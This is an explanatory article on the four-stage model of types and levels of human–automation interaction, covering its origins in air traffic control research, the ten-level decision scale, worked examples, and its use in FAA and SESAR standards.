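# The Four-Stage Model of Types and Levels of Automation

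## Background: dividing work between people and machines

The four-stage model of types and levels of automation is a framework for deciding which parts of a job a machine should do, and how much of each part. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set it out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), published in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics, Part A*. They wrote for designers of systems in which a person keeps some responsibility for the outcome. All three worked in human factors, the study of how people perform with the equipment and procedures around them.

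The four-stage model addresses the design problem of which tasks to give a machine and how far to automate each one. A person in charge of a complex system, such as an anaesthetist during an operation, an air defence operator or a securities analyst, has to make decisions fairly quickly from many changing sources of information. A computer could gather the readings, combine them into one picture, recommend an action, or carry it out.

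Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defined automation as a device or system that does all or part of a function that a person used to do or conceivably could do. Their definition is slightly broader than the one in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a panel on which all three had served. The panel counted only functions that a person had previously carried out. Under the broader definition, a computer that projects the path of every aircraft in a region counts as automation even if no controller ever attempted the whole calculation. Both definitions allow for partial automation, which the model depends on.

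Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do and can give them new work in coordinating with the machine. Shipping offers good examples, several of them from Lee and Seppelt's handbook chapter *Human Factors in Automation Design*. Automation has cut the crew of a cargo ship or tanker from 30 or 40 people to as few as 8 to 12. A crew that small is enough on the open sea, where machinery does most of the work, but it also has to handle the port, where machinery does much less. Newer radar equipment lets an officer follow more vessels at once, so the officer needs a better grasp of the rules on which vessel gives way. Yet 75% of the questions on the US Coast Guard's examination for radar operators tested skills that the equipment had made unnecessary.

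### Two older rules for what to automate

One rule is to automate whatever engineers can automate at a reasonable price. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted technical capability and low cost as reasons to automate, provided that the person's performance in the resulting system does not suffer. They objected that the rule leaves the person with whatever tasks remain, which nobody has designed as a job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had similarly argued in 1983 that designers leave operators the hardest tasks because they could not automate them. Operators then have less practice for these tasks, since they no longer do the easy ones that kept them in touch with the system. The 1998 panel more bluntly rejected the availability of computer technology as a reason in itself for automation.

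The other rule is to give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Its classic statement is the Fitts list, eleven comparisons in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited.

| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
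| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

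Parasuraman and colleagues made the practical objection that designers had found it hard to turn such a list into an actual design. Others had more basic objections. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan granted that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but thought that comparing people with machines misled designers, because once they describe a person in the terms they use for a machine, they can always imagine a better machine. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers do not have fixed strengths to trade against each other, since each new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at.

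De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the Fitts list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, pointing out that the 1951 report included a careful warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. They conceded that machines had since overtaken people on some items, but held that the list still captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine does it better. As they acknowledged, this defends the list as a theory that explains decisions already made. Such a theory gives little help to a designer who has yet to decide, which was the use that Parasuraman and colleagues had in mind. Fitts himself took a harsher view than either side, and in 1962 called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

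Both rules treat a task as belonging either to the person or to the machine. The 1951 report had already gone beyond that. In the last of the four possible roles it described for the controller, people keep primary control while equipment analyses, transmits and displays the data for them. This automates the handling of information but leaves decisions to people, which is close to what the 2000 model recommends for risky work.

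*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a single scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the computer gives no help, and at the highest it acts and ignores the person. The scale mainly described who makes and carries out decisions, and hardly covered machines that only collect or interpret information.

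### What automation does to the person

If designers cannot decide what to automate by looking at cost or by comparing the abilities of people and machines, they need another test. Parasuraman and colleagues first considered how automation affects the person working with it, using four concepts that human-factors researchers had already studied.

**Mental workload** is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. Designers usually hope that automation will lower it, and it often does, but sometimes when workload is already low. The flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along a programmed route, reduces pilots' workload during the quiet parts of a flight. It adds to their workload before landing, because they must program it while they carry out landing procedures and talk to controllers. Lee and Seppelt, like others, call this pattern clumsy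 automation.

The usual measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. The person then goes through the fifteen possible pairs of these six items and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating the overall score is

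score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose an air traffic controller rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The score is 970/15, or about 65. A plain average would be about 48, because it would count physical demand, which hardly matters at a radar screen, as much as mental demand. According to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), the questionnaire has become the de facto method for measuring workload in cockpits, hospitals, control rooms and classrooms. It records how hard the work felt, and a person can find a task easy while missing much of what is going on.

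Most researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of **situation awareness**, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant information, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller might see that two aircraft are at the same height, understand that their paths cross, and expect them to come too close within a few minutes. Automation can weaken all three levels. The 1998 panel cited a study in which automatic updating of flight strips, the slips controllers use to record each flight, left controllers less aware of the traffic when the radar failed. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Wickens describes one likely cause, the "generation effect": people remember actions better when they generate them themselves.

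People cannot easily report what they failed to notice, so researchers test them. Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions about the current situation. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, for example, describes a flight-simulator experiment that was stopped six times, for no more than five minutes each, to ask 38 written questions in all. Participants turned to the right to answer so that they could not see the flight displays, and their score was the number of correct answers.

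Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies and put SAGAT's sensitivity to differences between conditions at 94%, compared with 64% for its main rival, in which people answer questions while they keep working. The two methods predicted performance equally well. Endsley was judging her own method, but Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) also favoured it in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measuring tools. They concluded that SAGAT may be the best current practice, though it is awkward to use. They also found that researchers still disagree about what situation awareness is, and that some regard it as only a label for various mental processes. A SAGAT score is therefore good evidence of what a person knew when the task was frozen, but weaker evidence of any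 single underlying faculty.

**Complacency** means monitoring reliable automation too little to catch its occasional failures. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite positioning had silently failed. The navigation system went on estimating the position from speed and heading, and the electronic chart showed the ship on course while it drifted miles away. For more than 24 hours the crew trusted the chart over other sources of position, and did not act on lights on the shore or the changed colour of the water. Lee and Seppelt also blame the chart, which did not indicate that the quality of its data had changed. Complacency and the chart's design are probably both needed to explain the grounding.

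Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. When people only had to monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. When they also had other tasks and the automation was highly and consistently reliable, they detected failures less well than people who did the same task by hand. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise traces complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers usually measure complacency by the failures people miss or the time they take to notice them. These measures are open to some dispute, because a person who monitors carefully can still miss a failure.

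**Skill degradation** is the loss of an ability through disuse once a machine does the task. The 1951 report gave the standard example of a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing and may lose the skill of landing by hand. Some airline pilots now switch off the autopilot occasionally to stay in practice. The 1998 panel had no doubt that skills decay in this way, but said that nobody knew how fast air traffic controllers would lose theirs. It also thought the loss might sometimes be acceptable. Controllers with a good automatic display of future flight paths might get worse at projecting those paths in their heads but better at resolving conflicts between aircraft. The direct way to measure the loss is to have people do the task by hand again and compare the result with their earlier performance, or with that of people who never had the automation.

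Researchers often describe a person in this condition as **out of the loop**. The loop is the cycle in which someone acts on a system, sees the effect and acts again. Automation breaks it when the machine acts and the person only watches. Paper mill operators lost part of the loop when their employers moved them from the factory floor to control rooms, because many had judged the process by the machinery's vibration, sound and smell. Someone out of the loop may understand the situation less well, have less practice at the task and be less inclined to check. These problems can stay hidden until the automation fails and the person has to take over.

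### The air traffic control panel

In the early 1990s, members of the US House Subcommittee on Aviation feared that further automation of air traffic control would leave controllers less able to monitor the process, step in when software failed, or take over by hand. At the request of the Federal Aviation Administration, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, set up a sixteen-member panel in autumn 1994. Wickens chaired it, and Parasuraman and Sheridan were members.

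The panel's first report, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), dealt with the existing system and adopted the principle of human-centred automation, which is automation designed to work cooperatively with its operators. Its second report, in 1998, dealt with future systems. The panel judged that the ten-level scale described the choice of decisions and actions, and added a separate scale for information. A system's place on the information scale depended on how far it had each of six features, including filtering out irrelevant data, combining raw data into more useful quantities and showing how certain its information was. A third scale, for carrying out an action, had only two levels, manual and automated. It applied only where the person still made the choice, since at the higher levels of decision automation the computer acts by itself.

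The panel also recommended lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain and risky consequences. A computer may safely decide to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the results are predictable. The results of an instruction to a pilot are less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may misunderstand.

Two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens expanded these three scales to four by splitting the information scale into one for acquisition and one for analysis. They also gave the action scale a full range of levels instead of two, and proposed the model for automated systems in general.

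## The four types of automation and their levels

To keep two aircraft apart, an air traffic controller looks at the radar display, works out that their paths will cross, decides to send one of them higher and tells its pilot to climb. A machine could do all or part of any of these steps and leave the rest to the controller. Parasuraman and colleagues used a simple four-stage account of how people process information to describe such arrangements, and matched each stage with a class of functions that a designer could automate.

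| Stage in a person | What the person does | Matching type of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory processing | Points the eyes and ears, registers signals and attends to some of them | Acquisition |
| Perception and working memory | Consciously perceives the information, holds it in mind, combines it and draws inferences | Analysis |
| Decision making | Chooses between the possible actions | Decision |
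| Response selection | Carries out the chosen action | Action |

The four types of automation are information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each type has its own range of levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can have a high level of one type and a low level of another.

### Acquisition and analysis

Acquisition automation senses and registers data. At the lowest level, the machine only moves a sensor. Civil air traffic control radars sweep the sky in a fixed pattern, while a military radar may lock on to a target it has detected. An industrial robot with visual and touch sensors also acquires information when it finds and grasps an object.

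At a middle level, the machine organises incoming data. Electronic flight strips could list aircraft in the order in which the controller should deal with them, and the radar display could highlight the data block (the on-screen label showing an aircraft's details) of an aircraft with a potential problem. The controller can still see every aircraft in both cases, and so can find the right one even if the machine highlights the wrong one. Filtering is more complex. The machine selects certain items and may show only those, so the controller cannot find an aircraft on the screen if the filter has removed it.

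Analysis automation takes over work that people do through working memory and inference. At a low level, it makes predictions. For example, some cockpit displays show the projected course of a nearby aircraft, and trend displays in nuclear power plants use a model of the process to show the plant's anticipated state beside its current one.

Integration, which combines several variables into a single value, is a higher level. For example, a display can draw several readings as one polygon, so that the operator notices a change in its shape instead of comparing the readings one by one. With the converging runway display aid, a controller doesn't have to mentally project the approach path of one aircraft onto that of another landing on a converging runway. More complex forms include "information managers", programs that summarise data to suit the user's situation.

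### The ten levels of decision automation

Decision automation is the only type for which Parasuraman and colleagues gave a numbered scale. It is a version of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, and the table runs from high to low:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Makes every decision and acts on it, whatever the person wants |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person |
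| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 6 | Acts on its own suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 5 | Acts on its own suggestion once the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests a single option |
| 3 | Offers a short list of options |
| 2 | Offers every option |
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |

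If a system warns a controller that two flight paths conflict and suggests one way to resolve the conflict, it is at level 4, because the controller can choose another solution. At level 6, the system would carry out its own solution unless the controller stopped it in time.

The scale puts the levels in order, but the steps between them are of different kinds. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer options. If the person does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upward, the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about it. A system at level 8 is therefore more automated than one at level 4, but calling it twice as automated would be meaningless.

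### Where analysis ends and decision begins

An expert system is a program that applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, choose this". Engineers have written them for medicine, military command and routing pilots around bad weather. Parasuraman and colleagues classed them as decision automation because a program that chooses an option, unlike one that only draws inferences, must assume, explicitly or implicitly, how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

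Take a hospital program that estimates the probability that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An estimate of 30% is analysis. Advice to start treatment is a decision, because it depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *M* the harm of leaving sepsis untreated and *N* the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the correct choices do no harm, treatment is the better choice when

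*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, which means when *p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

If untreated sepsis is nine times as bad as needless treatment, treatment is warranted above a 10% chance of sepsis, so a patient with a 30% chance should get it. If untreated sepsis is only one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 40%, and the same patient should not. Two hospitals could therefore agree on the estimate and still disagree about the advice. A doctor could also accept the estimate but reject the advice for a patient who tolerates the drug badly.

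Alarms blur the line between analysis and decision. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's Human Factors Design Standard, warns that a system designed to avoid every miss will probably give frequent false alarms. Anyone who sets an alarm's threshold has to weigh one kind of error against the other. A sepsis alarm that sounds at a 10% probability therefore reflects a judgement about how bad each error is, although it recommends no treatment. A defender of the four-stage model could reply that the alarm only commits staff to look at the patient. Even so, a program that shows a probability separates analysis from decision much more clearly than one that shows only an alarm.

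### Action automation

Action automation carries out a choice and typically replaces the person's hand or voice. Its level depends on the share of the work that is automatic. With a photocopier, users can sort the pages by hand or have the machine sort, collate or staple them.

The automated handoff in air traffic control is a slightly more complex example. Each controller is responsible for one sector of the airspace and hands an aircraft over to a colleague when it moves into the next. With an automated handoff, the controller decides to transfer the aircraft and presses a single key, and the computer does the rest. This is a high level of action automation, although the computer may have had no part in the decision. In 2000 designers were considering a similar system for the cockpit, where one key press would load a flight plan sent from the ground into the flight management computer,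 so pilots would no longer have to type it in. Parasuraman and colleagues also counted software "agents" as action automation, because they track what someone is doing on a computer and carry out some of the subtasks.

### One system, four levels

Each type has its own level, so a system is described by a profile of four levels. Parasuraman and colleagues contrasted two imaginary systems: system A has moderate to high acquisition automation and low levels of the other three types, while system B is high on all four. A fuller example is a hospital system that combines the sepsis program with bedside monitors and an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a controlled rate.

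| Type | What the equipment does | What the staff do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Monitors record pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and highlight abnormal readings as an alert | Look at any reading, highlighted or not | Middle |
| Analysis | The program combines the readings and laboratory results into one probability of sepsis | Judge whether this diagnosis fits the patient | High |
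| Decision | The program recommends one drug at one dose | Accept the advice or order something else | 4 |
| Action | The pump delivers the drug for several hours | Set the rate and start the pump | High |

If the hospital now lets the program change the dose by itself and inform the staff afterwards, the decision level rises from 4 to 7 and the other three levels stay the same. Another ward might have the same monitors and pump but no program, so its doctors diagnose and choose the drug unaided. Its profile would be middle for acquisition, manual for analysis, 1 for decision and high for action. A single overall level could not show that the wards differ only in analysis and decision. This matters because a designer may want to raise one level without changing the others.

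Only the 4 in the profile comes from a published scale. The other three entries are judgements made by comparing the equipment with the paper's examples.

### Two systems for avoiding the ground

Two systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground show that even the numbered scale leaves some room for dispute. Parasuraman and colleagues put the ground proximity warning system of the time at level 4, "suggests one alternative". That wording clearly fits, because the system recommends a single manoeuvre and the pilot can ignore it.

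Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) at level 7. In 2000 it was a proposal for combat aircraft, and they described it as taking control if the pilot does not. At level 7, however, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. A system that gives the pilot a chance to pull up first is closer to level 6, which allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

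There is still a case for level 7, because a pilot who pulls up makes the computer's action unnecessary rather than vetoing it. If the pilot does nothing, the computer flies the manoeuvre without asking. The paper's own description fits level 6 better, though, because the pilot's chance to act comes before the automatic action. The mismatch probably arises because the table has no level for a computer that waits to see whether the person will act.

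The choice between levels 6 and 7 matters less than the step from level 5 to level 6. After Auto-GCAS entered service, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that it had saved an unconscious F-16 pilot. A level 5 system would have waited for the pilot's approval, and the aircraft would have crashed.

### What the model leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues called their four-stage account of human information processing "almost certainly a gross simplification". In most tasks the stages depend on each other and overlap in time. People also act in order to perceive, as when they turn their heads to see better, so the stages can form cycles of perception and action instead of a sequence. The researchers said they wanted a structure useful in practice and did not mean to settle how the mind works.

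The overlap affects machines too. One of the paper's examples of acquisition is a display that highlights an aircraft with a possible problem, but a program must first analyse the data to find that problem. Designers can still use the model if they agree on how to classify such cases, but analysts have found realistic scenarios difficult to classify.

The paper also contains no scales for acquisition, analysis and action. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that the ten levels could apply to these types with some modification, and that each type would need a different number of levels, but they gave only examples. They offered the model as a simple guide and a starting point, and did not claim that it provided comprehensive design principles.

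Others have since tried to supply the missing scales. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, kept the four types and defined six levels, from 0 to 5, for each of them. All five work for Airbus Defence and Space. In their scale for acquisition, the levels above 1 depend mostly on who controls the criteria by which the machine selects information:

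| Level | Acquisition in the GALA framework |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operators gather the information themselves, perhaps with binoculars |
| 1 | The system gathers and displays it |
| 2 | The system also combines, filters or highlights it, using the operator's settings |
| 3 | The system or its designers set the criteria, and the operator can change them |
| 4 | The operator can see the criteria but cannot change them |
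| 5 | The operator can neither see nor change the criteria |

This ordering differs from the one in the 2000 paper, where a higher level of acquisition meant a more complex operation on the data. The GALA framework puts a filter that follows the operator's own settings at level 2 and the same filter with hidden rules at level 5. The GALA ordering arguably comes closer to what a level is meant to measure, which is how much of the function the machine does. Because the two orderings differ, two analysts who both accept the four types could give the same filter quite different levels.

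Ruscio and colleagues applied their scales to the arrival manager, a tool that works out the landing order of aircraft and how much time each must gain or lose. They suggested level 3 for acquisition and 5 for analysis, but only 2 for decision, because the tool selects some advice that the controller has to approve. Action is at level 0, since the controller instructs the pilots. They were still validating the framework when they published it. They also doubted whether the four stages, devised with ordinary computers in mind, are detailed enough for artificial intelligence. They noted that the stages may leave out the effects of the operator's experience and complacency.

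### Adaptive automation

In adaptive automation, the level, and perhaps even the type, changes with the situation during use, so designers do not have to fix the four levels in advance. Parasuraman and colleagues gave an example from air defence, where the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, an attack in which the aircraft climbs sharply from low height, could switch all the aircraft's defensive measures to a high level of automation. Otherwise they would stay at a low level or off. Other designs change the level when measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded. Ruscio and colleagues suggested that, as traffic becomes more complex, an arrival manager could move from level 2 to level 3 for decision and from 0 to 4 for action, while acquisition and analysis stayed the same. They distinguished adaptive from adaptable changes. As the terms are usually used, the system makes adaptive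 changes and the operator makes adaptable ones. With either kind, the operator must also keep track of who is doing what at the moment, and one rule in the FAA chapter is that the system should make this clear.

### Use in American aviation standards

The FAA adopted the levels more fully than the types. Its 2003 chapter includes a table of all ten levels, with "the system" in place of "the computer", and cites the 2000 paper among its sources on levels. The chapter also limits automation to suggesting a preferred option where uncertainty and risk are greater, a rule taken from the 1998 panel. It covers acquisition and analysis together in a section on information automation and has separate sections on decision aids and control automation, a division closer to the 1998 panel's three scales than to the four types.

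The chapter also keeps the older rule for dividing work, that designers should automate only functions that machines perform well. Another rule concerns actions that people have performed together so often that they do them as one unit with little effort. Designers should automate all of such a unit or none of it, since automating only part brings no advantage. The 2000 model has no such rule, since it treats every intermediate level as a possible design.

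The current edition of the whole standard is Ahlstrom (2016), *Human Factors Design Standard*, which FAA staff cite as HF-STD-001B. The standard replaced a 1996 guide. The FAA turned the guidelines into requirements that each programme can tailor, and widened them to cover both air traffic systems and technical operations, the work of keeping FAA equipment running.

Five years later, Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a new chapter on automation for the FAA. They kept a section on decision aids and the table of ten levels, which now has the 1978 report as its only source. The draft has no separate sections on information, adaptive or control automation, though many of the rules on displaying information remain under other headings. They added rules on transparency, meaning that users should be able to understand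 what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. They moved material on alarms and training out of the chapter for use in other documents. The draft is only a proposal, and the December 2016 edition is still active.

More recent FAA work on aircraft, as opposed to air traffic control, uses different categories altogether. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) is a basis for discussing how to approve highly automated aircraft. It separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, such as a fuel calculation, and then puts each automated task into one of four categories:

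| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The categories suit a regulator, who has to decide how reliable the equipment must be and what the pilot must be able to do. They do not separate choosing an action from carrying it out. The framework shares the 2000 model's focus on particular tasks. The FAA insists that designers automate tasks and not whole aircraft, and considers "autonomous aircraft" too broad a term for setting requirements.

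### Use in European air traffic management

SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, adopted the four types most closely. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published its taxonomy of automation levels in 2012. Save (2014) explains in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* that the project team wanted guidelines for choosing levels. After studying 26 automated functions on the ground and in aircraft, the team gave each of the four types its own scale, because the ten-level scale mainly covers decisions. Above the manual level, there are five levels for acquisition, five for analysis, six for decision and eight for action.

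In Save's example of a collision warning, a separate scale for action distinguishes two cases in which the decision is equally automated. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) gives pilots a single instruction, such as to climb, when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot flies it while the crew monitors and can take over. Save put the decision at level 4 of 6 in both cases, but the action at level 2 of 8 when the pilot flies and level 6 when the autopilot does.

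On the ten-level scale, the version that the pilot flies looks like level 4, a single suggestion, and the Airbus version like 6 or 7. The decision level therefore appears to rise, although the computer chooses the manoeuvre in exactly the same way. The upper half of the scale combines choosing an action with carrying it out, which also helps to explain the trouble with Auto-GCAS. Save's classification is puzzling too. It counts an instruction that a pilot carries out by hand as "automatic decision making", presumably because the pilot receives one directed action and is expected to follow it.

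The taxonomy can also distinguish between two versions of the same kind of tool. Some programs for detecting conflicts between aircraft check a planned instruction only when the controller asks, while others raise alerts automatically. Both do analysis, but the second kind has a higher level of automation. According to the validation reports that Save's team analysed, the first kind was better suited to traffic with many climbing and descending aircraft, where predictions were less accurate, because it gave fewer nuisance alerts.

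The team also used the four types to reconsider the common belief that aircraft are more automated than air traffic control. The functions they studied on the ground were mostly acquisition and analysis, while those in aircraft were mostly action. Save called the belief only partly true, since people tend to regard the replacement of a human action as "real" automation. The sample was small, and the team chose it to build the taxonomy, so it cannot show how common each type is.

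The four types have spread beyond aviation to at least the oil industry. *Levels of automation*, on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' reference site PetroWiki, presents them to engineers as a first way to sort tasks.

The European ATM Master Plan, the long-term plan for air traffic management (ATM) in Europe, is now in its 2025 edition. Its *Automation roadmap*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, describes levels by the role that remains for the person:

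| Level | Role | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Makes all decisions, using overviews of the feasible options |
| 2 | Director | Evaluates the solution that the automation considers best, improves it if necessary and has the final say |
| 3 | Supervisor | Decides which tasks or aircraft the automation handles, and can override it |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Supervises a system that runs fully autonomously within set limits |

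The planners expect European air traffic management to operate at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 in 2045. In this edition, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* now aligns the automation strategy with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's artificial intelligence roadmap. That roadmap has six levels, based on how much control and oversight people keep. Where the automation uses artificial intelligence, the planners match each SESAR level with one of these six.

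A level in the roadmap describes a person's whole role, so designers would have to work out the profile behind it. At level 2, the automation does all the calculations and proposes a solution that the person may change, which corresponds to high analysis automation and roughly level 4 on the ten-level decision scale. This description does not specify how the system should filter its data or who should send the instruction to the aircraft. Level 4 of the roadmap also includes some adaptive automation, because the system suggests returning to level 3 or lower when it detects that it may leave its set limits.

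## The criteria for judging a level

A profile of four levels describes a system, but a designer also has to know whether those levels suit the people who will work with it. Parasuraman and colleagues set out a procedure for judging this in a flow chart, which amounts to five steps:

1. Choose a type of automation, such as decision automation.
2. Propose a level for it.
3. Work out how that level would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills (the **primary criteria**), and adjust the level if the effects are harmful.
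4. Consider how reliable the automation would be and what its errors would cost (the main **secondary criteria**), and adjust the level again.
5. Repeat the steps for the other types.

The designer may repeat the evaluation several times, because a change that solves one problem can create another. Each time, the designer considers how the equipment affects its operator before considering its reliability and cost, so a cheap and dependable machine can still fail at step 3.

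In a hypothetical example from Parasuraman and colleagues, earlier research or a model indicates that people and the system as a whole perform better at level 4 than with manual operation, and that performance gets worse above level 6. Level 4 is then the lower bound, because a lower level would give up a known benefit, and level 6 is the upper bound. The designer uses the secondary criteria to choose between levels 4, 5 and 6.

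For the hospital's sepsis program, the choice would be between recommending a drug (level 4), ordering it once a doctor approves (level 5) and ordering it unless a doctor objects within, say, ten minutes (level 6). If the drug is dangerous for some patients, the designer would probably prefer level 4 or 5, since a busy doctor can easily miss the deadline.

This example is simpler than most real evidence. It includes no results for levels 2 and 3, and if level 3 also helped, the lower bound would fall. It also assumes that every level between the bounds is acceptable, which may be false because the steps on the scale differ in kind. For example, at level 5 the operator has to approve each suggestion before the machine acts, which could be more tiresome than letting it proceed at level 6.

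### The primary criteria

Parasuraman and colleagues expected automation to improve mental workload mainly at the first two stages. An operator without help has to search for readings, remember them and combine them, and a machine that lists the readings by priority or merges them into one picture removes much of that effort. The evidence in 2000 came largely from studies of displays. Pilots had benefited from the horizontal situation indicator, a map-like instrument that shows the aircraft's position and planned route together, and from displays that predict where nearby aircraft will go, which also helped them detect hazards. The goal was a workload appropriate to the task, which is not always the lowest possible.

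Clumsy automation adds to the operator's workload instead of reducing it. Parasuraman and colleagues traced it mostly to systems that are hard to set up or engage, which add mental work, and physical work too if the operator has to enter a lot of data. The extra load does not depend on the stage or the level. A sepsis program that reads laboratory results directly and one that makes a nurse type them in could have the same profile, but only the second would add to the work of a busy ward. The workload test therefore applies to a particular design, not to a level in general.

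Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens expected automation to harm situation awareness mainly at the decision stage, for two reasons. People are less aware of changes that another agent makes, whether machine or person, than of changes they make themselves. Also, someone who has to choose an action must look at the information that bears on it. If a program regularly makes the choice, the operator has less reason to look and may lose the overall picture. The support came from laboratory experiments and theory about passive monitoring. Neither reason is specific to computers, and a doctor who signs whatever a trusted colleague prescribes could lose track of a patient in the same way.

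Workload and situation awareness are also hard to separate. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) argues that pilots achieve awareness only through active attention and inference, which use up mental capacity, so staying aware is itself part of their workload. If so, workload may fall because the machine has removed tedious searching or because the operator has stopped working out what is going on. A designer who scored the two criteria separately could count the second kind of fall as a benefit.

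Parasuraman and colleagues again began their discussion of complacency with decision automation. An operator whose machine nearly always chooses well may stop checking the machine or the information behind its choices. Their main evidence was a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people missed automation failures when they had other tasks to do. They also cited a computer simulation of learning, which suggested that people learn to monitor a process differently when they control it by hand than when a machine controls it.

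Wrong cues can also cause complacency at the information stages. In a simulated air-to-ground targeting task cited by Parasuraman and colleagues, pilots detected a target less well when a cue pointed them away from it, even though they knew the cue was not perfectly reliable. Other work had found that people neglect the parts of a display that a cue does not mark. Parasuraman and colleagues called such effects "complacency-like" because the pilots were searching hard in the wrong place rather than failing to check. They did not know whether the effects were equally strong at every stage. Only one experiment, by Crocoll and Coury, had compared stages directly, and it suggested that wrong advice does more damage than wrong information.

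The expected harm to skills also comes from automating the decision stage, because operators eventually become worse at decisions that a machine consistently makes for them. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on a large body of research in cognitive psychology on how people forget what they do not practise, but they had less evidence from automation itself. They cited a simulation of a remotely controlled robot arm that moved hazardous materials. After the automation malfunctioned, operators who had been working with an intermediate level of decision automation did better than those who had been working with a higher level. An experiment is usually too short for much skill to fade, so this result probably reflects the operators' understanding of the situation when the automation failed more than lost ability.

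Three of the four criteria therefore pointed to the decision stage, but the evidence was uneven. It was strongest for the claim that people with other tasks monitor reliable automation poorly, and weakest for the claim that this harm is worse at one stage than another. Parasuraman and colleagues did not consider these criteria complete, and mentioned other problems, including low trust and mode confusion, in which an operator is mistaken about which setting the machine is in.

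### The secondary criteria

The benefits to workload and awareness are unlikely to last if the automation is unreliable. Engineers estimate reliability with methods such as fault trees, which trace how failures of parts could combine into a failure of the whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues warned against accepting these estimates uncritically. A figure such as .997, or a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours, looks exact but is an estimate of an average, and the designer needs to know how much the true values vary around it.

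The variation can be large for several reasons. Suppose engineers arrived at .997 by running 1,000 trials and seeing 3 failures. By the usual statistical standard, the results are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.7 in 1,000. Or suppose that a conflict detector is always right in ordinary weather and right 97% of the time in storms, which make up a tenth of its use. Its average is then

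0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.997

A controller working through a storm will see 3 failures in 100 cases instead of 3 in 1,000, and will see them during the hardest part of the job. The mean time to failure can be similarly misleading. If devices fail at a constant rate and last 100,000 hours on average, nearly one in ten will fail in the first 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous use.

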